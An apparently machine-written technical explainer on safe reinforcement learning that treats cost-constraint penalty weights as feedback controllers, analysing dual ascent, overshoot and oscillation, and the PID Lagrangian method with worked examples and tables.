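# Feedback control of constraint weights in safe reinforcement learning

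## Constraints, penalty weights and feedback control

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. In most current work, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters.

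Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, which is a problem where errors do damage. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, gives the example of a factory robot that may start by flailing at random as it learns to assemble widgets, and could hit people working nearby. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such events within set limits, both during and after training. One of the most common methods subtracts a weighted penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the safety limit and falls while the agent is below it. The method is therefore a feedback controller, like a thermostat, and has the problems that feedback controllers have.

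### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Researchers in this area usually keep safety out of the reward and give it a signal of its own, the cost. In Safety Gym a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach goals or press buttons. It earns reward for progress on the task, and it incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a vase. The paper behind the test suite, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treats the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the de facto standard for stating such problems. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions and a limit for each. With a single cost, the problem is:

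maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is the total reward it earns on average, J_C(π) is the total cost it incurs on average, and d is the cost limit, which a person chooses. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) defines both totals in general with discounting, so that later rewards and costs count for less, but its experiments control the plain sum of costs over an episode (one attempt at the task). Episodes in Safety Gym last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25, one of the values used in the experiments, allows the robot an average of 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000.

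Nine episodes with no unsafe steps and one with 250 have the same average as ten episodes with 25 each, so a limit on the average does not distinguish between them. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions: a limit on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some threshold, a limit on the average over the worst fraction of episodes, or a separate limit for every state. Most methods that adjust a penalty weight still regulate the plain average.

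### The penalty weight as a price

The classical way to handle a constraint of this sort is to fold it into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training searches for the policy that maximises L and, at the same time, the λ that minimises it. This enforces the limit because, if a policy's cost is above d, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the cost is below d, the bracket is negative and L is smallest at λ = 0, which leaves only the reward. The term λd does not depend on the policy, so for any given λ the agent maximises J − λJ_C.

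In that expression, λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard zone gains the robot 3 points of reward and adds 1 unit of cost. The shortcut then has a net gain of 1 point at λ = 2 and a net loss of 1 point at λ = 4. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and keep adjusting the fine until the car meets it.

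The penalty weight λ also has a geometric meaning on a plot of the highest reward that any policy can reach at each level of cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes the slope of this curve as the extra reward gained by allowing one more unit of cost. The right λ for a cost limit d is the slope at d.

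### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

If a right λ exists, a designer could in principle fix it in advance. Spoor and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the penalised problem can replace the constrained one when λ is optimal. They also quote a warning from a different paper, by Santiago Paternain and colleagues (2019), that finding this value "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

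Choosing λ is difficult partly because the correct value depends on the scales of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues consider two problems that are identical except that the rewards in one are larger by a constant factor. If that factor is ten, the best policy is the same in both, but the correct λ is ten times as large in the problem with larger rewards. The correct value also varies strongly between tasks, and within a task it varies with the limit, because the curve of reward against cost is steep in some places and flat in others.

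Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a desired level of safety into a penalty weight before training. Too small a penalty lets the agent learn unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may prevent it from learning anything. Researchers therefore have to find the weight by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties across deep learning, gives the example of training a network with at least half of its parameters at zero. A systematic search over fixed weights needed seven runs, whereas a method that adjusts the weight during training can meet the requirement in one.

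Ramirez and colleagues' second test required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a fixed weight that works, so the test mostly shows how precisely each setting must be chosen. It is also a small classification problem, without the noisy cost estimates of reinforcement learning.

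Sometimes no fixed weight works. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, in the interior of the range. With a fixed weight c, the penalised objective cos x + c sin x is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the range. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the limit, and for c above 1 it is at 0, where cos x is larger than the limit requires. CMDPs avoid this problem in theory, because a policy can choose at random between a cautious and a reckless behaviour and so reach any average cost in between, but neural networks only approximate this.

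A weight λ that is right for the final policy can be wrong earlier in training. As the agent gets better at earning reward, the pressure on the cost changes, and each update moves the policy only part of the way towards the best response to the current λ. Stooke and colleagues conclude that λ may have to change during training, even if its initial value is right for the final policy.

### What a limit changes

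A limit is set directly on the outcome, in the units of the cost. People can check it and argue about it, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Ramirez and colleagues argue that lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a language model must give no unsafe responses, but under a fixed penalty it may give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade.

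A fixed weight and a limit also differ once the agent is safe enough. Ray and colleagues think safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A fixed weight still favors every further reduction. Under a limit, λ falls while the cost stays below d, and training shifts back towards the reward. But cost up to d then carries no penalty. Where reward and cost conflict, a well-trained agent will tend to end up near the limit, so d has to be a level that people can accept.

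Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties, rather than limits, suit soft preferences and proxy quantities without a clear threshold. Some of the harm scores that developers use for language models may well be proxies of this kind.

### The feedback loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, an engineering textbook chapter, introduces the subject with a household furnace. The owner sets the thermostat to 65°F, the setpoint, and a sensor measures the room temperature. If the room is too cold, the control logic opens the gas valve and the furnace heats the house. The furnace shuts off slightly above 65°F, the house loses heat to the colder air outside, and the cycle repeats.

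This is a feedback, or closed-loop, system because the measurement influences the action. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the result. The chapter compares the two for a car set to travel at 65 mph. An open-loop cruise control picks a throttle angle that gives 65 mph on level road, and a 1% uphill grade then slows the car by 5 mph. With a controller that corrects the throttle according to the speedometer, the same hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. A fixed penalty weight is open-loop control, since the designer sets it in advance and nothing corrects it when the resulting cost is too high or too low.

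Stooke and colleagues recast constrained reinforcement learning as a closed loop. The parts correspond as follows.

| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Training with a cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | Furnace and house | The policy and the algorithm that updates it |
| Measurement | Room temperature | Average cost in the latest episodes |
| Setpoint | Temperature on the dial | Cost limit d |
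| Controller | Thermostat | Rule that sets λ |
| Control signal | Gas valve open or shut | Current value of λ |
| Disturbance | Heat escaping outdoors | Pressure on the cost as the agent learns to earn more reward |

In symbols, with θₖ for the policy's parameters at iteration k:

θₖ₊₁ = F(θₖ, λₖ), yₖ = J_C(πₖ), λₖ = h(y₀, …, yₖ, d)

Each iteration runs the current policy πₖ for a batch of episodes, estimates its cost yₖ, uses the control rule h to compute λₖ from the costs so far and the limit, and updates the policy using the objective J − λₖJ_C. Nobody has a formula for F, the effect of a training update on the policy, so the controller has to rely on measured costs, which are noisy because each comes from a finite sample of episodes. Because λ cannot go below zero, the controller can push the cost down but not up.

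The most common controller in industry is the PID controller. FBSwiki's *PID Control*, the companion page to a textbook chapter, describes its output as the sum of three terms, each scaled by an adjustable gain (K_P, K_I and K_D). The proportional term responds to the present error, here the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. The integral term responds to the accumulated error, so it keeps growing while the cost stays above its limit. The derivative term responds to the error's rate of change, and so to where the cost is heading. Dual ascent, the standard way of updating a Lagrange multiplier, uses only the integral term.

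### Policy updates and language models

The controller sets the penalty weight λ, and a separate algorithm updates the policy. This is usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO compares the probability of each sampled action under the new policy with its probability under the old one, and clips the objective so that moving this ratio far from 1 brings no further improvement. This keeps updates small, so a change in λ takes several updates to have its full effect on the cost.

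Developers also use PPO and related algorithms to fine-tune language models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the language model's responses. In RLHF, the policy is the language model's distribution over responses to a prompt, and each episode is one prompt and one response.

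A language model starts this last step with many abilities worth keeping, so the objective usually includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood when the step began. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt x and responses y from the trained model π, it is the average of

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. If the trained model gave each of its responses twice the probability the reference model does, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. Training maximises the average reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β, the KL coefficient, keeps the model closer to where it started. This expression has the same form as J − λJ_C, with the KL divergence in place of the cost J_C, so choosing a fixed β poses the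 same problem as choosing a fixed λ. A controller can instead adjust β to hold the divergence near a target.

### Proxies in the loop

A controller acts on a measurement, which may differ from what people care about. Lambert describes the reward in RLHF as a proxy for human preferences. Costs can also be proxies, as when contacts with obstacles or a network's harm score are used to measure harm. Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function. They answer that developers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that a cost for striking a person would carry over between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling widgets. However, a learned cost is still a measurement and has its own errors.

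Control engineers know that a sensor's reading can misrepresent the condition it is meant to measure, depending on where the sensor is placed. A thermostat near a fireplace can read 68°F while someone in the study is cold. Pearson's chapter also describes a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap.

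## The Lagrange multiplier as an integral controller, and why costs overshoot

Dual ascent, the standard rule for the penalty weight λ, usually starts at or near zero. After each batch of episodes, it moves λ in proportion to the difference between the average cost and the limit:

λ ← (λ + K_I(J_C − d))₊

The plus sign outside the bracket turns a negative result into zero, so the agent never earns a bonus for unsafe behaviour. K_I sets the step size. If K_I is 0.01 and the limit is 25, a batch with an average cost of 65 raises λ by 0.4, and one with an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1.

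Researchers have proved that, under suitable assumptions, this rule eventually finds the right λ. But λ grows only while the cost exceeds the limit, so some violations have to happen before the penalty is strong enough. The cost then often swings back and forth across the limit before it settles.

### Deriving the rule

For any given λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of the penalised objective that any policy can reach:

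D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

D(λ) is the dual function. If a policy meets the limit, J_C(π) − d is zero or negative, so the penalty term adds to the reward or leaves it unchanged. D(λ) is therefore never lower than the best reward available within the limit. The optimal multiplier, λ*, is the λ that minimizes D(λ) and so gives the tightest upper bound on that reward.

Dual ascent searches for λ* by moving downhill on D. A small change in λ affects D(λ) directly, through the penalty term, and indirectly, by changing the best policy. The indirect effect is negligible because the policy was already at its maximum, a result known as the envelope theorem or Danskin's theorem. The slope of D is therefore −(J_C − d), measured at the best policy for the current λ, and a downhill step adds K_I(J_C − d) to λ. The word "ascent" comes from textbooks that state the original problem as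 a minimisation, which flips the sign of D.

The derivation requires the optimal policy for the current λ. In practice, the policy is usually still approaching that optimum during training, which is one reason for the problems described below.

### A running sum of errors

Write eₖ for the error in batch k, which is J_C(πₖ) − d. As long as λ stays above zero, each update adds one more error to the total:

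λₖ = λ₀ + K_I(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ)

λ is a running sum of past errors, scaled by K_I, which is why dual ascent counts as integral control. The sum is reset to zero whenever it would go negative, so a long safe period does not offset later violations.

While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling fast. Suppose that the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the cost falls by 10 with every batch:

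| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Error | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| λ after the batch | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

λ is at its highest when the cost falls back to the limit of 25, so the pressure to cut the cost is strongest when no further cut is needed, and the cost keeps falling. λ decreases only as errors below the limit accumulate, and it is at its lowest when the cost next rises through 25.

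When the cost oscillates smoothly, λ therefore lags it by a quarter of a cycle. If the error is sin(ωt), its integral is −cos(ωt)/ω, which lags the error by 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in a training run where a simulated four-legged robot had to press buttons with a cost limit of 200. They describe it as characteristic of badly tuned integral controllers.

The running sum also determines how much violation must occur before λ reaches its final value. If λ must climb from 0 to 2 and K_I is 0.01, the errors along the way must add up to 200, whether from 20 batches that are each 10 over the limit or 200 batches that are each 1 over. Developers can lower this total by raising K_I or by starting λ closer to its final value, if they know roughly what that is.

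The advantage of integral control is that λ can settle at a positive value only when the error is zero, which means the cost is exactly at its limit. Integral control also doesn't require knowing λ* in advance.

### What the convergence results assume

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of D(λ) and the best reward available within the cost limit. If it were large, minimising D(λ) would be of limited use. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in a CMDP if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps costs strictly below the limit (Slater's condition).

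The proof describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs. If one policy earns 10 at a cost of 0 and another earns 16 at a cost of 50, then some policy earns 13 at a cost of 25. The curve of best reward against cost therefore never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points, which is enough to show that the gap is zero.

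A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can approximate any policy to within ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. They concede that most networks in this literature do not approximate every policy closely, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

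The zero gap also depends on a single, fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain and the agent has to prepare for the worst case. The gap in this example is positive and closes only when the uncertainty disappears. The gap may also be positive for a robot trained in simulation for a world that differs from the simulation.

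A zero duality gap means that λ* exists and is worth finding, but it doesn't guarantee that training finds it. Paternain and colleagues analyse an algorithm that trains a policy almost to its optimum for the current λ, takes one step of dual ascent, and repeats. They prove that D(λ) then comes close to the best achievable reward, with an error that depends on how well each round trains the policy, the network's precision and the step size. The guarantee can be loose. With a reward and cost of at most 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and a small cost limit, a step size of 0.01 adds about 50 to the error bound, even though the total reward cannot exceed 100.

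They tried the algorithm on a grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one. The constraint was to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each λ, the duality gap vanished. With a single policy update per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory predicts that it stops short of zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases.

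Training a policy to convergence before every change in λ usually takes too much computation, so in practice the policy and λ change together. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed a method of this kind, with an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and cost. According to the summary by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, λ converges to λ* provided the actor and critic learn on a faster timescale than the multiplier.

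Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, spell out what a faster timescale means. Let η₁(k) be the multiplier's step size at update k and η₂(k) the policy's. They require:

Σ η₁(k) = Σ η₂(k) = ∞, Σ (η₁(k)² + η₂(k)²) < ∞, η₁(k)/η₂(k) → 0

The step sizes sum to infinity, so training can reach any value from any starting point. Their squares have a finite sum, so random errors average out. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's goes to zero, so λ changes slowly enough to be effectively constant while the policy updates. The proof therefore holds λ fixed while the policy converges, then follows λ on the assumption that the policy has always converged for the current λ. The critic has to update faster than the policy. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses three step sizes, for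 the critic, the policy and the multiplier, and each becomes negligible relative to the one before it.

Stooke and colleagues cite Tessler's paper, along with Paternain's, for convergence to optimal policies. Tessler's theorem establishes only convergence to a fixed point that meets the limit, which need not be the best such policy. It also assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit, so an agent that only tried to reduce its cost would always end up safe. Tessler and colleagues note that if this assumption fails, training can settle on a policy that breaks the limit.

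### Why a slow multiplier permits many violations

Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy satisfy all the conditions. With these step sizes, if the cost stays 1 above its limit, λ rises by only about 6.9 between the thousandth update and the millionth. The theorem still holds because it describes what happens as the number of updates goes to infinity, which allows any finite number of policies to violate the constraint along the way.

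Stooke and colleagues likewise conclude from the convergence proofs that if λ has to move more slowly than the policy, the agent may go through many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. In *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Dai, Ji and colleagues add that a lagging multiplier is too low while the cost is rising and later grows too large, which makes the agent more cautious than the limit requires.

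Tessler and colleagues warn that if λ starts large, the heavy penalty may lead the agent to focus on the constraint, ignore the reward and get stuck with a poor policy. They started λ at 0 in their robot experiments and at 0.6 in a small grid world.

Experiments rarely follow the learning-rate schedule that the theory assumes. In their robot experiments, Tessler and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0003 for the policy and 0.0000005 for the multiplier, so the policy's rate was 600 times larger. To avoid oscillations, they also reduced the multiplier's rate, repeatedly scaling it by 1 − 10⁻⁹. Even if they did this at each of the million samples in a run, the rate would fall by only 0.1%, so the ratio of the multiplier's rate to the policy's would stay far from the theorem's limit of zero. The constraint capped average motor torque at 25%, and three of the six robots ended slightly above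 it, at 25.2%, 26% and 26.7%.

With a fixed step size, λ can keep moving around λ* indefinitely. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) notes that its multiplier converges to λ* only if the steps shrink over time, and that with the fixed steps used in its experiments, the distance from λ* stays bounded but does not vanish. The final value in those experiments was still close to the optimum. A fixed step is also useful because λ can still respond late in training if the agent discovers a new and more dangerous way to earn reward.

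### When λ* is not enough

If exactly one policy is best at λ*, a developer who knew λ* could set it once and do without the controller. But often several policies tie at λ*, and then fixing the multiplier may not be enough.

The duality example has a cost limit of 25 and two policies, a cautious one that earns 10 at a cost of 0 and a reckless one that earns 16 at a cost of 50. The best solution is to follow each for half of the episodes, which earns 13 at a cost of 25. The extra reward per unit of cost is 6/50, so λ* is 0.12. At λ*, the reckless policy has a penalised reward of 16 − 0.12 × 50 = 10, the same as the cautious policy and every mixture of the two. Training at λ* could therefore produce the cautious policy, which gives up reward that the limit allows, or the reckless one, which has twice the permitted cost. Changing λ does not help, because the reckless policy is best at any lower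 value and the cautious one at any higher value.

The duality gap is zero here, since D(0.12) is exactly 13. A zero gap means the two problems have the same best value, but it does not determine which of the tied policies training will find. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the constrained optimum, even though the gap is zero.

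If λ follows dual ascent and the policy always switches to the best response, λ hovers around 0.12 and the agent alternates between the two behaviours. The average cost over many batches approaches 25, but no single policy in the sequence has to be the right mixture. A developer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may therefore get the reckless one.

### Mass, spring and friction

Ties are an extreme case, and costs also oscillate in problems with a single best policy. John Platt and Alan Barr worked out why in the 1980s, for neural networks of the time. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, consider the problem of minimising a function f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, where x is a list of parameters. In reinforcement learning, f would be the negative of the reward and g would be the cost minus its limit. If training takes very small steps, it approximates two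 differential equations, where a prime denotes the rate of change over training time:

x′ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ′ = αg

The parameters move downhill on the penalised objective, and λ integrates the constraint error at a rate α, which plays the part of K_I. Differentiating the equation for x′ gives

x″ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)x′ − λ′∇g

and substituting αg for λ′ gives

x″ + A x′ + αg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring. The term x″ is the acceleration, and the last term is the spring force, which pulls x towards the points where the constraint holds, more strongly the further away x is. A is the damping matrix, and A x′ acts as friction. Platt and Barr define an energy as the sum of a motion term, |x′|²/2, and a spring term. With α included, the spring term is αg²/2, and the energy changes at the rate −x′ᵀA x′. If A is positive definite, this rate is negative whenever x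 is moving. If x and λ also stay bounded, the energy falls until x comes to rest with the constraint satisfied.

Damping comes from curvature. ∇²f measures how quickly the slope of f changes, so diminishing returns in the reward add damping. The term λ∇²g adds damping if the cost rises more and more steeply as x moves, and reduces it if the cost levels off. The rate α appears only in the spring term, so raising it stiffens the spring without adding damping, which makes the oscillations faster.

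Platt and Barr's two applications are consistent with this analysis. In the travelling salesman problem, they stretched a closed curve across a map so that it passed through every city while staying as short as possible. The objective was quadratic and the constraints were piecewise linear, so the damping was always positive, and the curve attached to the cities for any constraint strength above zero. In a decoding problem, the objective was linear and one constraint was nonlinear. The method produced oscillations that never died out, so they had to add a further penalty to the objective to stop the oscillations.

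For a neural network policy, the damping matrix is −∇²J + λ∇²J_C, where the second derivatives are taken over all the policy's parameters. This matrix is not guaranteed to be positive definite. If learning one skill makes the next easier to learn, the reward has increasing returns, and the damping is negative in that direction.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has a single parameter x, which describes how boldly a robot drives. The reward is −(x − 3)²/2, so the robot would do best at x = 3 if nothing held it back. The cost is x and the limit is 1. The best permitted policy is therefore x = 1. The slope of the reward there is 2, so λ* = 2. The equations are:

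x′ = 3 − x − λ

λ′ = α(x − 1), with λ ≥ 0

Training starts at x = 0 and λ = 0. While x is below 1, the error is negative, and the floor holds λ at zero. The robot learns as if there were no limit, and x reaches 1 after about 0.4 units of time. At that moment x is still rising at speed 2, and the penalty is only starting to grow because λ is still zero.

Write u for x − 1, the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. From here on,

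u″ + u′ + αu = 0, starting from u = 0 and u′ = 2

The curvature of the reward gives a damping coefficient of 1, which is just enough to prevent oscillation when α = 1/4. In that case the solution is u = 2te^(−t/2), where t is the time since the crossing, and it peaks at 4/e, or about 1.47, when t = 2. For larger α, the solution is u = (2/ω)e^(−t/2) sin(ωt), with ω = √(α − 1/4). The table gives the results for three values of α. Total excess is the area between the cost curve and the limit during the first violation.

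| α | Highest cost | Highest λ | Lowest cost afterwards | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.47 | approaches 2 from below | stays above 1 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.33 | 0.82 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2.89 | 0.68 | 0.7 |

With the slow multiplier, the cost never oscillates, but it rises most of the way to its unconstrained value of 3 and then falls so slowly that it is still 0.1 over the limit about 11 units of time after the start. With the fast multiplier, the peak is lower and the violation is shorter, but λ overshoots its target by almost half, and the cost drops well below the limit before it recovers.

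The convergence theory assumes a slow multiplier, which corresponds to a small α. With a small α, the policy always has time to catch up and nothing oscillates, but the total excess is largest. λ has to rise to 2, and it rises by α times the accumulated excess, so the first violation must have a total excess of at least 2/α.

With a fixed weight of λ* = 2, the first equation becomes x′ = 1 − x, and x approaches the limit from below without overshooting. Spoor and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained simulated robots on four navigation tasks. With the weight fixed at the best value they could find, return rose gradually and training was more conservative. Under dual ascent, the robots first pursued reward and then came back towards the limit. Final return was about the same for both methods on the two simpler tasks, but higher for dual ascent on the two harder ones. Spoor and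 colleagues attribute this to its less cautious path. All four tasks involve similar collision avoidance, and training on the hardest had not fully converged, so this is weak evidence that early overshoot helps in general.

Without curvature, the oscillations never stop. If the reward is changed to 2x and the cost is still x, then x′ = 2 − λ, the damping term disappears and u″ + αu = 0. At α = 4, the cost swings between 0 and 2 while λ swings between 0 and 4. The average cost over each cycle is 1, so the limit holds on average, but the robot exceeds it half of the time. This is also a case of tied policies, because at λ = 2 every x has the same penalised reward.

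The linear case resembles a real CMDP because total reward and total cost are both linear in the share of time a policy spends in each state and action. This linearity closes the duality gap but provides no damping. Any damping has to come from elsewhere, such as how a network's parameters map to those shares or the algorithm that updates the parameters.

### Further sources of lag

The worked example assumes exact and immediate measurements. Suppose instead that training moves in steps of a third of a time unit, and that λ responds to the cost from before the latest policy update. At α = 4, each swing is then about 30% larger than the last, until the floor at λ = 0 stops the growth. With the same steps but up-to-date costs, the swings shrink, so a one-update delay can make a stable loop unstable.

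Noise makes these delays hard to avoid. In the experiments by Stooke and colleagues, a batch contained about 13,000 steps, enough for roughly 13 complete episodes. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 50, the average of 13 episodes will typically be off by about 14. A developer can reduce this error by averaging over more episodes, but some of them will then come from earlier versions of the policy. A small K_I also smooths out noise, because positive and negative errors cancel in the running sum, but it makes the multiplier respond more slowly.

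Partly trained policies also add lag. *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the distance between the optimal dual value and the best one reached in K updates by a sum of three terms. The first reflects how far λ started from λ* and shrinks as K grows. The second is proportional to the multiplier's step size. The third is the average amount by which the policy fell short of the best response, and more updates do not reduce it unless the policy gets closer to that response. The bound applies only to the best multiplier in the run, so it does not rule out λ moving away again afterwards.

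How well the policy follows changes in λ depends on λ itself. A large λ makes the penalised objective steeper, so a learning rate that suited a small λ can become too large. Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with a cost limit of 10. With λ fixed at 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the cost above the limit. With λ fixed at 5, the lower rate worked better. Since λ changes throughout training, no constant learning rate suits every stage. Chen and colleagues derive learning rates that fall as λ rises, but the derivation assumes convexity, which they acknowledge reinforcement learning problems generally lack.

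Stooke and colleagues address the same problem by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the size of the policy updates steady. The cost then has weight λ/(1 + λ) and the reward has weight 1/(1 + λ). This can add a delay when λ is large. Raising λ from 9 to 19 increases the cost's weight only from 90% to 95%, so the extra penalty has little effect, but λ has to come all the way down again before the reward regains its influence.

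The λ that holds the cost at its limit can also change during training. If this required λ rises steadily, the controller has to raise λ at the same rate, and an integral controller raises λ only while the cost is above the limit. The cost therefore stays above the limit by the required λ's rate of increase divided by K_I. If the required λ grows by 0.001 per batch and K_I is 0.0001, the cost stays 10 units too high for as long as the growth lasts.

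Adding momentum, a standard way of smoothing and speeding up training, to the multiplier's updates does not cure the oscillations. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) gives theoretical and experimental reasons for this. Momentum carries past updates forward, and the running sum already depends too much on the past.

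A developer can also raise K_I. Stooke and colleagues observed overshoot or slowly settling oscillations in most Safety Gym tasks under dual ascent. When they increased K_I on one of the harder tasks, the oscillations became faster and smaller and then disappeared, much as the worked example suggests, but the robot's return also fell. On another task, they traced the lower return to the multiplier, which had started to jump between extremes in response to noise. As a result, the agent learned almost nothing about the reward in many updates.

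## Adding proportional and derivative terms: the PID Lagrangian method

Raising K_I makes the multiplier λ respond sooner to violations, but it also makes λ follow noise in the cost estimates. Stooke and colleagues keep K_I moderate and add proportional and derivative terms. In their PID Lagrangian method, λ depends on the accumulated past error, how far the cost is currently above its limit, and how fast it is rising. They knew of no earlier work that did this for a learned Lagrange multiplier. They note that even recent optimisation textbooks describe only multiplier updates based on the constraint's value, not its rate of change.

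### The algorithm

The developer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. Two stored numbers, the integral I and the previous cost J_prev, start at zero. After each batch of episodes, the controller receives the average cost J_C and takes five steps:

1. Δ ← J_C − d
2. ∂ ← (J_C − J_prev)₊
3. I ← (I + Δ)₊
4. λ ← (K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)₊
5. J_prev ← J_C

Δ is the current error. ∂ is the rise in cost since the last batch, and the plus sign sets it to zero when cost falls. The derivative term therefore counteracts increases in cost but does not slow decreases. Without the plus sign, a rapidly falling cost would lower λ and weaken the penalty while the agent was still over the limit.

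The integral I is the running sum of errors, and its plus sign means that it is clipped at zero, so past safety can't offset later violations. Suppose the limit is 25 and an agent spends 100 batches at a cost of 10. An unclipped sum would reach −1,500. If the cost then jumped to 50, the sum would take 60 batches to climb back to zero. Engineers call this build-up windup. The algorithm sets no upper bound on I, so a long violation can still make I large, and I shrinks only while the cost is below its limit.

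Dual ascent adds a step to the previous λ, whereas this controller recomputes λ each time. The two give the same result if K_P and K_D are zero. The table uses the earlier example, with a limit of 25 and K_I = 0.01, plus a proportional term with K_P = 0.02.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| λ, integral only | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
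| Proportional term | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| λ, both terms | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With both terms, λ starts high, peaks in batches 2 and 3, and is already falling when the cost reaches its limit. Once the cost is below the limit, the proportional term is negative and lowers λ faster.

A negative proportional term can also cancel the derivative term. For example, if an agent has I = 0 and K_P = K_D = 0.02, and its cost has just risen by 10, the derivative term is 0.2. If the cost is now 5 below the limit, λ is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent is penalized before its cost exceeds the limit. If the cost is 15 below, the sum is negative and λ stays at zero.

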